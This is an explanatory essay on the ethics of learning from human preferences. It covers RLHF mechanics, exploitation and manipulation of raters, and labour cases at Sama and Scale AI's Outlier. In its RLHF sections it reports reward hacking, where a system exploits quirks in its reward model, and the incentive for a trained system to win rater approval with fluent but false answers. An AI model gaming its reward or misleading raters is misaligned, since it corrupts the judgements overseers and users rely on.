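# Ethical Risks of Learning from Human Preferences: Exploitation, Manipulation of Raters and the Protection of Participants

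## How AI systems learn from human judgements, and what is owed to those who give them

Companies that build chatbots and similar AI systems train and test them partly on human judgements. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or presses a thumbs-up button under a single answer, and the company uses many thousands of such choices to change how the system replies. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use these judgements to predict which outputs people will approve of, then train the model to produce such outputs. A rater is anyone whose judgements go into this process, whether a paid contractor, a user of the product, a volunteer or a participant in a study.

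A company can underpay raters or give them disturbing text to read. The AI system they rate can mislead them, because training rewards their approval. Researchers can steer their answers, or study them without asking. Judging complaints about such treatment requires some knowledge of how RLHF works and a working idea of exploitation, manipulation and consent.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained system

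Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert says a core reason the method works is that picking out a good answer is far easier than writing one.

Developers begin by collecting preference data, which are records of which output a person judged better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this for an early assistant. A rater typed a message, saw two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. Raters could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a moderate preference counted as much as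 a strong one.

Next they fit a reward model, a model that predicts from preference data how highly people would rate an output. It is usually a language model that engineers have altered to return a single number, the score r, in place of text. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the formula above by assuming that each answer has a positive "strength" p and that the chance a rater picks A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The formula follows from writing each strength as exp(r), where r is the answer's score, and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)). The predicted chance of picking A is 50% if the two scores are equal, about 73% if A scores 1 point higher, and about 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these predictions,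 because they depend only on the gap between scores.

To fit the model, developers compute a penalty for each recorded choice, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. They then adjust the model to make the average penalty small. Suppose the current gap is 1 in favour of A. A choice of A produces a penalty of 0.31 and pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27, while a choice of B produces a penalty of 1.31 and pushes it narrower with a force of 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 choose A and 27 choose B, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.

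The formula treats every answer as having one true strength and every disagreement as noise around it. The 27 raters who preferred B may have had good reasons, or come from a different country, or known more about the subject, but their choices only make the gap in strength between the two answers somewhat smaller. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the underlying assumption that all preferences can be quantified back through centuries of decision theory, and point out that some economists reject it. They also hold that whoever builds an application with RLHF must be accountable for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

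In the last step, the system generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the model they started with. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic multiplied the measured drift, typically below 100, by 0.001, so the penalty was usually only a fraction of a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

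A reward model only predicts approval, and training favours whatever raises the prediction. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Bai and colleagues looked for it by splitting their data in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a system against one model and checked its answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training kept scoring the answers higher than the other did, a sign that the system had begun to exploit quirks in the model it was trained against.

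One test example shows such a quirk. Researchers wrote two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and detailed, but got the number of electors wrong. The reward models strongly favoured the fluent one. This was a somewhat unfair test, because the researchers wrote both replies by hand and the reward models had been trained only on machine-written text. But the raters had a related weakness, as they often preferred replies with broken web links. A reward model's score can therefore differ from what raters approve of, which can itself differ from what is true.

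### Who does the judging

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and developers usually reach them through vendors that recruit and manage raters. A small contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks. Users also supply judgements by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing between two replies that ChatGPT shows side by side. Visitors to the public website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) compare models and vote, and academic researchers recruit participants to make similar comparisons in studies. AI models now supply a growing share of the comparisons, though outsiders do not know the mix of human and machine judgements behind the latest systems.

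Little is publicly known about how developers collect human preference data. As of 2026, Lambert finds no openly released model that comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The Anthropic paper is therefore still useful as a historical example, because it is specific about the people who gave the judgements. It is old, so readers should not assume its numbers reflect current practice.

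Roughly 20 raters had supplied about 80% of the data when Anthropic's researchers began choosing whom to keep working with. The researchers read samples of the raters' conversations and kept those who wrote with sophistication and variety, without checking whether the raters' choices of the better reply matched anyone else's. When the researchers later checked, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper mentions hopes for the "wisdom of the crowd", though 20 people is a small group to describe that way.

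The regular group later settled at around 30 people, about half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and half from Upwork, where the company could pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk raters took on more work and worked faster, as their pay encouraged them to, and produced 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. Of the 28 raters who answered a demographic survey, 19 were white and none was over 54. According to the paper, the company tried to pay well above California's minimum wage, raised rates when a slow model made tasks take longer, and talked with the regular raters daily.

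A larger pool of raters mostly did red teaming instead, in which people attack a system to expose its faults. The researchers instructed them to make the assistant behave badly and, at each turn, to pick the *more harmful* of its two replies. The conversation continued from that reply, so it tended to get worse. The researchers also told raters that the project was confidential and that they should share no details. They warned them about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the ordinary task.

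Bai and colleagues chose this design to let raters explore how far the assistant could go wrong. They came to regret part of it, because the data contained plenty of examples of what to avoid and very little about how to answer a harmful request well. They advised others to have raters pick the better reply. Their objection concerned the quality of the training, but the design also affected raters' working conditions, since it determined how much ugly text they had to read in an hour.

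### Exploitation

Exploiting someone, in the moral sense, means taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen even when they agree and benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) distinguishes exploitation that leaves the victim worse off from exploitation that benefits both sides. Badly paid rating work, if exploitative, would usually be the second kind, since raters take the job because it is better than their alternatives. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with such a deal.

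One approach to exploitation looks at how the parties divide the gains. If an employee's work is worth $10 an hour to the employer, and the employee needs $2 an hour to survive, the arrangement creates $8 of gain each hour. At a wage of $3, the employer keeps $7 of that gain, and the complaint is that the worker's $1 share is too small.

A fair deal need not split the gain equally. If a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water and values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9% of the gain, yet nobody thinks she has exploited the seller. Philosophers have therefore looked for other benchmarks. Alan Wertheimer proposed the price that a competitive market would set if neither side were under undue pressure or short of information. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder ask whether the weaker party gets enough to meet basic needs. A rating job could pass the first test and fail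 the second, because a competitive wage may be very low where many people want the work. Dividing the gain would also require measuring it, and no one can say how much any one of the roughly 162,000 comparisons in Anthropic's project added to the value of the finished assistant.

Other accounts start from the vulnerability of the person exploited. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, holds that exploiting people means using them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and that we find this shameful to do and degrading to undergo. Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, classes both vulnerability and domination accounts as theories about freedom, separate from theories about fairness. On Vrousalis's own domination account, exploiters enrich themselves by using their power over others to get them to act. Someone applying these accounts to rating work would ask what other work the rater could find,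 and whether the company can cut her off without giving a reason, before asking about her wage.

Richard Arneson objects that we use each other's needs all the time without wronging anyone. A sandwich seller profits from a customer's hunger, but the customer has no complaint if the price is fair. This objection is hard to answer without reintroducing fairness. For rating work, it seems sensible to record both the terms and what made the rater accept them. Benjamin Ferguson adds that the exploiter must believe, or be negligent in failing to believe, that the gains wrong the other party. Negligence matters for a developer that buys judgements through a vendor and never asks what the raters receive.

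The non-worseness claim, as philosophers call it, is a serious objection to calling any mutually beneficial deal wrong. Suppose a company has every right to hire nobody in a certain country, but offers low-paid work there. People accept freely, both sides gain and no outsider suffers. On this view, the offer cannot be morally worse than staying away, which would have helped no one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim. One reply is that the job should be compared with a fair deal, and by that comparison the worker has lost something. Another accepts the claim but concludes that a rich company that stays away and does nothing may also behave worse than we had supposed. Neither reply removes the practical worry that banning a bad job may leave people with a worse one or none. Wood suggests that governments can also reduce the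 vulnerability itself, for instance with a safety net.

Although this objection is a fairly good defence of low pay, it is a poor defence of concealed risk, because it applies only to deals that both sides consent to and gain from. If nobody warned a rater that the texts would describe violence, her consent is doubtful, and if the work leaves her ill, it is doubtful that she gained from it.

### Manipulation

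Manipulation is, roughly, influencing someone's beliefs or choices by means that bypass or subvert their own judgement, but there is little agreement on a more precise definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts the proposed definitions by whether they stress bypassing reason, trickery or pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. In arguments about AI systems, the features usually proposed as marks of manipulation are incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

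Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) creates an incentive to influence what raters believe, because training rewards whatever raises predicted approval, and an answer can raise it by being better or by only looking better. This incentive is not in itself manipulation, since a shopkeeper who labels goods honestly also profits from what customers believe.

Whether manipulation requires intent is a harder question. Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need not mean to lead anyone astray, as long as they aim to get their way and are reckless about the means. Even this weaker condition is hard to apply to software. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of a web page and keeps the ones that hold people's attention. It may well settle on versions that we would call manipulative if a human designer had picked them. One could drop the requirement of intent,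 or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. Michael Klenk proposes a test of indifference, under which influence is manipulative when it proceeds without regard to whether it shows people any reasons. Another option is to blame designers who took too little care. The choice matters for systems that come to mislead their raters without anyone intending it.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which its target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The definition is incomplete, because nagging and guilt trips can be manipulative while being visible, but it is still a useful test for what researchers do to raters. Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only honest replies. This steered their judgements openly, so a rater could think about the instruction and disagree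 with it. Getting the same result by quietly changing how the screen presented the replies would have been manipulation by this test.

Some people defend quietly steering raters by saying that steering is unavoidable. One of the two replies a rater compares has to come first, and a surgeon has to describe the same operation either as one that 90% of patients survive or as one that kills 10%. The encyclopedia's answer is that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but this does not entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

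Few philosophers think that manipulation has to cause harm. Tricking people for their own good still seems objectionable, though harm makes it worse. When raters are manipulated, the harm may also fall on other people. A rater who is fooled by a fluent but false answer perhaps loses nothing and still collects her fee, but her mistaken choice goes into the training data and affects the system's users.

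### Consent and the Belmont principles

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, which is one reason they wrote about manipulation before most philosophers did. Consent is informed when a person agrees freely, understands what will happen, and can refuse or withdraw. The Belmont Report of 1979 is the best-known American statement of what researchers owe the people they study. A national commission wrote it after the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers observed the course of syphilis in Black men for decades while withholding treatment.

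The report rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to do so. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing a study's possible benefits and minimizing its risks. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. It forbids choosing people because they are poor, easy to reach or easy to control.

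Under the Belmont Report, valid consent has three parts. Researchers must tell people the study's purpose and procedures, its risks and expected benefits, and that they may ask questions and leave at any time. They must present this information in a way people understand, which a long form in legal language may not achieve. And people must agree voluntarily, without threats or undue influence. The report allows researchers to withhold some information when full disclosure would ruin the study, but only if this is truly necessary, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to tell people afterwards where appropriate.

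Undue influence, as the report uses the term, includes offering an excessive reward to get someone to agree. Research ethics and the ethics of work can therefore raise opposite concerns about pay. A labour advocate worries that a rater's fee is too low, while a research ethicist may worry that it is high enough to make the person ignore the risks. Both can be right. For example, $5 an hour can be an unfair wage for reading violent text and still be more than a desperate person feels able to turn down.

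The Belmont principles apply to research, and whether a rater legally counts as a human subject is a separate question. Still, one person can be a worker, a target of influence and a research participant at once. A Mechanical Turk rater on Anthropic's project was paid by the task. In the later stage of the work, she chatted with a model that the company retrained about once a week to win the approval of people like her. She may also have filled in the survey, which asked about ethnicity, sexual orientation and disability, and whose results appeared in a published paper. Different rules cover each role, so a company can comply with one set and break another. Contract and employment law govern her pay. Rules against deception, where they exist and apply, govern what the company and its model may lead her to believe. Research regulations, which require review by an ethics committee, may or may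 not apply to her choices and survey answers.

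## Labelling abusive text in Kenya for OpenAI

In November 2021 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco vendor with a large office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers in Kenya read and labelled the passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture, suicide or murder in graphic detail. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the project for TIME magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

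These workers labelled passages that seem to have come largely from the internet. They did not compare chatbot answers, so their labels were not preference data. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector of toxic text, which it built into ChatGPT to catch abusive output before it reached users. The work also helped the company remove such text from the training data for later models.

The case is still relevant to human feedback, because teaching a system what not to write usually requires someone to read examples of it. Anthropic's red-teaming raters were in a similar position, since they had to pick the more harmful of two replies. The labelling also requires similar judgement. One Sama worker had to label an explicit story that began with a rape, but whose victim later seemed to respond willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence, and Perrigo found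 no reply in the document where she had asked.

### Pay and workload

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama split the workers into three teams, for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were "agents", the most junior grade. According to three employees, an agent received a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. This came to at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and $1.44 for an agent who beat every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could take home up to $2 an hour.

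Sama disputed the reported pay and workload. The table compares the two accounts and includes figures per shift and per passage, calculated from them for a nine-hour shift.

| | Workers' account | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2.00 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Take-home pay per shift | $11.88 to $18.00 | $13.14 to $33.66 |
| Passages per shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Average time per passage | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
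| Worker's pay per passage | 4.8 to 12 cents | 19 to 48 cents |
| Sama's fee per passage, at $12.50 an hour | 45 to 75 cents | $1.61 |

The top of the workers' range is a little misleading because it is based on a quality analyst's wage. An agent could earn at most 8.6 cents a passage. Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74.

The two sides' figures for the lowest hourly wage differ by only 14 cents. Most of the gap in pay per passage comes from their disagreement over how many passages workers read, which also matters more for the workers' health. Over five shifts, a worker would read 350 passages by Sama's count and between 750 and 1,250 by the workers' count. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, so at the faster pace a worker would have had to skim the longer ones or make up the time elsewhere.

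Sama said its $12.50 fee also covered premises, benefits, and the pay of quality analysts and team leaders. If so, each hour Sama billed paid for more than one person's time, and the difference between $12.50 and $1.32 was not all profit. Nobody has published accounts that show how much Sama kept.

### Counselling and responsibility

All four workers said that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, and that pressure to be productive kept them from attending. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests to see a counsellor alone. Sama said the claim about group sessions was incorrect, and that workers were entitled to both individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, who it said were available at any time.

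Both accounts could be partly true, because workers may have been entitled to counselling without having time for it. By the workers' figures, an agent who spent an hour with a therapist would leave 17 to 28 passages unread, and an agent's commission depended partly on speed.

OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health care. Its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit material, gave sensitive text to specially trained workers, and let anyone opt out without penalty. Even without a formal penalty, opting out probably cost workers money, because the $70 bonus came with the explicit material and those who later moved to other projects lost it.

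### Evidence of psychological harm

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a passage about sexual abuse. These reports are serious, but they come from four of about 36 workers, and those who agreed to talk to a journalist may have been the ones who suffered most. Based on the interviews, the share of workers harmed could be anywhere from one in nine to all of them.

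In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) gives another account from AI training, based on an interview in Nairobi with Michael Geoffrey Asia. Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company, then worked a second job secretly writing the messages of sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and his marriage suffered. His account doesn't show how much each job contributed to these problems.

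There is more testimony about the social-media moderation that Sama's Nairobi office did for Facebook. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators who judged hundreds of photos and videos in an eight-hour shift, with 60 to 70 seconds for each. One of them, an Ethiopian whom Hellerstein calls Wabe, opened a video of a massacre in his home country and recognized friends among the victims. He asked for a five-minute break, and his supervisor refused. He said that dozens of former colleagues now had PTSD and that he had struggled with thoughts of suicide. In 2024, lawyers for former moderators alleged severe PTSD, depression and anxiety among 140 of them.

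The 140 cases are stronger evidence than four interviews, but we can't estimate the rate of illness from them, because people who are ill have more reason to join a lawsuit. There is also no comparison group of similar people in other jobs. A comparison is especially important because many of the moderators were refugees or migrants. Wabe, for example, had been tortured and imprisoned in Ethiopia before he worked for Sama. Earlier trauma doesn't excuse an employer and may make such work more dangerous, but it makes the harm caused by the job itself harder to measure.

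It is also uncertain how far evidence about moderators applies to people who label text. Moderators watched real people die, sometimes people they knew. OpenAI's workers read descriptions, some of them fictional, but for longer at a time. The moderators' experience makes lasting harm from the OpenAI project plausible, and perhaps likely for some workers, but it does not indicate how many.

### Did the workers gain?

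The evidence on earnings is better. Before the OpenAI work began, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft ran a randomized trial of Sama's jobs, reported in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (2021). They randomly assigned applicants to training, training with a referral for a job at Sama, or a control group. The sample was 1,115 young people on low incomes, according to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. Because referrals were random, later differences in earnings between the groups are unlikely to reflect differences in talent or drive.

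People who received both the training and the referral earned 37% more than the control group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Training alone brought no gain in earnings or employment after two and a half years. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, reports that Sama paid about $301 a month with benefits, roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

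This seems to conflict with a comparison by Perrigo, in which an agent's take-home pay was below the $1.52 an hour minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi. Both comparisons can be correct, because Kenya has no universal minimum wage. The receptionist comparison may also be slightly unfair to Sama, since it compares pay after tax with a minimum that employers normally calculate before tax.

The trial is strong evidence that a job at Sama did not leave people poorer than they would otherwise have been. But it covered Sama's jobs in general, so its results on pay don't show whether a particular worker was better off for reading descriptions of child abuse. A 37% rise in income may make drawing boxes around cars worthwhile but fall far short of making up for PTSD caused by the work.

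### What happened when the work stopped

In February 2022 Sama started a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened the material. Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its OpenAI projects, eight months early. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000 in the end.

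The workers said their managers had also given another reason for ending the OpenAI work, which was TIME's exposé of Sama's work for Facebook. TIME published it on February 14, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down its work for OpenAI. Both explanations could be true, and the available evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

Sama moved most of the workers to lower-paid projects without the explicit-content bonus, and others lost their jobs. An agent earning $170 plus the $70 bonus lost 29% of fixed pay from the loss of the bonus alone. One employee recalled a meeting at which managers said they did not want to expose staff to such content again. The workers answered that "it was a way to provide for our families."

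This reply supports the practical worry behind the non-worseness claim, that simply ending a harmful job may leave people worse off. The people Sama said it was protecting had read the texts, knew what the work was like, and apparently still wanted it. However, this account comes from one employee's memory of one meeting, and others in the room may have felt relieved.

### Whether the deal was exploitative

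The deal was probably better than no work for workers whose health did not suffer. However, OpenAI and Sama could have offered the same work on better terms. If OpenAI had paid $1.32 more per hour and Sama had passed it all on, the lowest take-home wage would have doubled, and OpenAI's costs would have risen by 11%, or about $16,000 on a $150,000 project. This assumes that each billed hour corresponded to one hour of labelling, and it ignores tax. A lower quota or protected time with a therapist would also have cost money, but there is no sign that either would have made the project unaffordable. The workers' wish to keep their jobs is therefore weak evidence that the terms were fair.

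For accounts of exploitation based on how the parties divide the gains, the bonus is useful because it was the price Sama put on reading this material. An agent worked about 20 shifts a month, so the $70 monthly bonus came to roughly $3.50 a shift, or between 1.4 and 2.3 cents per passage on the workers' figures and 5 cents on Sama's. This looks very low, but the detector's value to OpenAI and the extent of the harm to workers' health remain unknown.

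Wertheimer's test, which uses the price in a competitive market free of undue pressure and ignorance, gives a less clear result. Sama's general wages were evidently competitive in Nairobi, since the young people it hired earned more than the control group. But a worker can't judge how much extra pay she should get for risking lasting mental illness if neither she nor her employer knows how large the risk is, and the bonus may have been low partly for this reason.

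The wage evidently helped to support families, but the figures do not show that it was enough to meet Sample and Snyder's basic-needs test. If mental health is a basic need, the dispute over counselling matters as much as the wage. Sama's account implies that the company met this need, while the workers' account implies that the support it offered mostly failed to do so in practice.

Wood's account of exploitation as taking advantage of a vulnerability fits this case fairly well. The workers had few comparable alternatives, so they stayed in a job they described as damaging. Arneson's sandwich-seller example is a weak defence here because the seller does not make the customer ill.

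Vrousalis's domination account draws attention to who made the decisions. According to the workers, Sama set the quota and refused individual counselling. Sama's executives decided to end the work, and the workers learned of it in a meeting. They had no effective say in that decision, even though Sama presented it as protecting them. Higher pay would not resolve this complaint, which seems to be the strongest one against the deal.

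Ferguson's condition of knowledge or negligence matters most for OpenAI, the buyer. OpenAI's statement listed the protections it thought Sama was providing, so the company evidently understood that the work was risky. If it never checked whether those protections existed, it was negligent. OpenAI has not said what checks it made. A labeller sent its researchers questions about a single passage, which makes it harder to argue that they could not have asked about conditions.

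The evidence supports calling the arrangement exploitative if the workers' account of quotas and counselling is roughly right. If Sama's account is right, the case for exploitation is much weaker and rests mainly on the low bonus and the workers' lack of power.

### Courts and organizing in Kenya

Kenyan courts have spent much time considering whether workers can sue the client as well as the vendor. Toussaint Nothias of New York University describes three Kenyan lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook. Two concern Sama's moderators, and the third concerns hateful posts during the war in Ethiopia. None is about the labelling for OpenAI, but the moderators' cases address a defence that OpenAI also used, that the vendor was responsible for the workers.

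Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, filed the first case in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, poor mental-health support and union busting. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Former employee sues Meta & its contractor Sama for alleged human trafficking* reports his claim that job adverts gave no warning of the extreme content, and Sama's reply that the allegations were "disappointing and inaccurate". If he is right, he did not give informed consent to the job. James Oyange, another Nairobi moderator, similarly told Cockerell (2025) that he had expected a customer-service role in a call centre (*In Kenya’s slums, they’re doing our digital dirty work*).

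In January 2023 Sama announced that it would leave content moderation and cut about 200 jobs, and Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. In March, 183 moderators sued over unfair dismissal, alleging that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. According to Nothias, a judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. In June the court issued an interim order requiring Facebook to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care. Mediation failed in October, and in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

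Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could go to trial. This was an important win for the workers, but it settled only that a Kenyan court may hear the cases. The technology news site Tech-ish reported in April 2026 that the larger case was still undecided, after the court postponed a ruling again in February.

Workers have also organized. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT announced a drive to form an African trade union. Asia is secretary general of a newer group, the Data Labelers Association, which is campaigning for better pay, benefits and mental-health services, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Workers at Sama and other companies have published reports on their own workplaces through a research project called the Data Workers' Inquiry. In one, Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist and former moderator,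 proposed a mental-health programme for data workers.

There is little sign that pay has improved. Koebler wrote in March 2026 that Kenyan data labellers often earn just a few dollars a day, less than the $11.88 a shift reported by the agents labelling for OpenAI. The figures do not prove a decline, because they cover different workers, and many of those Koebler described do not have a salaried job like Sama's. Sama said in April 2026 that its staff had living wages, medical cover and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners, according to TechTrends' *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026).

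Sama made that statement while announcing mass redundancies. Meta had ended another contract, this time mostly for data work, and Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep it. Vota points out that the favourable evidence about former Sama workers came from people who left one at a time, while the company was hiring. Nobody had studied what happens when over a thousand people with the same skills look for work in one city at once.

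The threat of such losses also affects politics. In *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has effectively sided with Meta. If so, the workers cannot count on the state to reduce the vulnerability that makes them accept poor terms.

Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that by November 2026 Sama was winding down and selling its assets, and that it blamed lawsuits in a letter to creditors. The same month the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* the group's complaint that the present system leaves workers pursuing a contractor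 while the client keeps the benefit. With Sama in liquidation, a judgment against it alone might pay workers very little.

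## Freelance raters on Scale AI's Outlier platform

Scale AI, a San Francisco vendor, runs Outlier as an online marketplace where freelancers write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct mistakes for AI developers. They usually work alone at home and the platform pays them by the task, whereas Sama's labellers in Nairobi had an office, a monthly salary and a manager. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, an announcement by the Vienna privacy group noyb, puts the number of Outlier freelancers at more than 900,000 and lists Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government among Scale AI's customers.

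AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, for which journalists interviewed more than 50 raters from Outlier and its competitors, quotes Outlier's general manager as saying that tens of thousands of people had earned money on the platform in the past year. The number who regularly earn money there is probably much smaller.

### From sign-up to removal

One interviewee, John, lived in Brighton and was about to start a PhD in literature. In December 2024 he answered an online advertisement for work at $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time.

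When John joined, Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023, last updated in July 2024) allowed the company to ask for proof of identity "in certain instances". Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) now allows the company and its contractor Persona to collect selfies, video and images of government ID when a rater signs up and "at regular intervals thereafter", and to use them to measure the rater's face. Scale AI may keep the verification data for up to two years after the rater last uses the service.

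The training that followed was unpaid. Over three months John spent about 36 hours on paid work and 12 on training, so his $15 hourly rate came to about $11.25 for each hour he spent. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025) reports that Scale AI told the news agency AFP its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. This could be true of John's advertised rate even though he earned less than the minimum for his total time. AlgorithmWatch also found British job advertisements that offered less than the minimum wage.

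Trained raters wait for tasks in a queue that is often empty. A rater in Portugal described emails arriving at about one in the morning to announce tasks that were gone by the time she woke up. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who spent two years studying Outlier, said of its promised flexibility that "you work when the platform wants you to". Raters also told him about bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. A rater who slept for eight hours would have less than five minutes for each task, and the bonus would add 50 cents to a dollar per task. This rewards raters for choosing quickly, although developers want careful judgements to train a reward model.

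A timer made by the software firm Hubstaff records raters' working time, and they pause it to go to the toilet. If they exceed the time limit for a task, they can abandon it or continue at a lower rate of pay. On some projects, a rater who doesn't finish within the overtime gets nothing. One American rater spent two hours reworking a document and faced losing all the pay because the system kept flagging an error she couldn't find.

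It is harder to establish how Scale AI scores raters. Its privacy policy allows it to use records of their activity to suggest tasks and to give customers "the most qualified individuals", so a rater's record can affect how much work she gets, but she may not know what is in it. A rater in India compared pairs of chatbot answers for about five hours a day and had earned $20 to $30 after around three days. Outlier then suspended his account and paid him nothing. It emailed him that he had breached its policy, but he could not get a proper explanation. John still had an Outlier account but had stopped bothering with it.

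### The complaints of October 2026

On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with data protection authorities, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each concerns one Outlier rater. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale AI has no main office in the European Union. The complaints target only Scale AI, not the developers that buy the raters' work.

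The first grievance is about trackers, code on a web page that sends information about the visitor to another company. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a Dutch rater's browser contacted services belonging to LinkedIn, Google and five other companies on a single day in May. Across the complaints, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers followed raters as they worked, and that companies including TikTok and Facebook received data such as raters' internet addresses and the pages they had open. Facebook's owner, Meta, also buys Scale AI's services and owns 49% of the company. If the allegation is true, Meta could learn about individual raters through data unrelated to the answers they rank.

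One tracker, Fullstory, allegedly recorded a French rater's cursor movements and typing, and sent data every few seconds. Researchers found that they could turn such a record into a video replay of an entire work session.

In the complaints, noyb also objects to repeated face scans and ID checks, which it considers invasive and says the company did not explain. Persona carries out these checks, but says in its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) that it acts on behalf of the client that hired it. If that describes its arrangement with Scale AI, then Scale AI rather than Persona must justify the scans.

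Finally, four raters asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says none received an answer. European law normally gives a company one month to reply, or three in complicated cases, and even the latest request was about five months old when noyb complained. This should be the easiest allegation to check, since a regulator needs only the messages. The lack of access also affects the other allegations, because raters can't challenge a low score or a suspension without seeing the records behind it.

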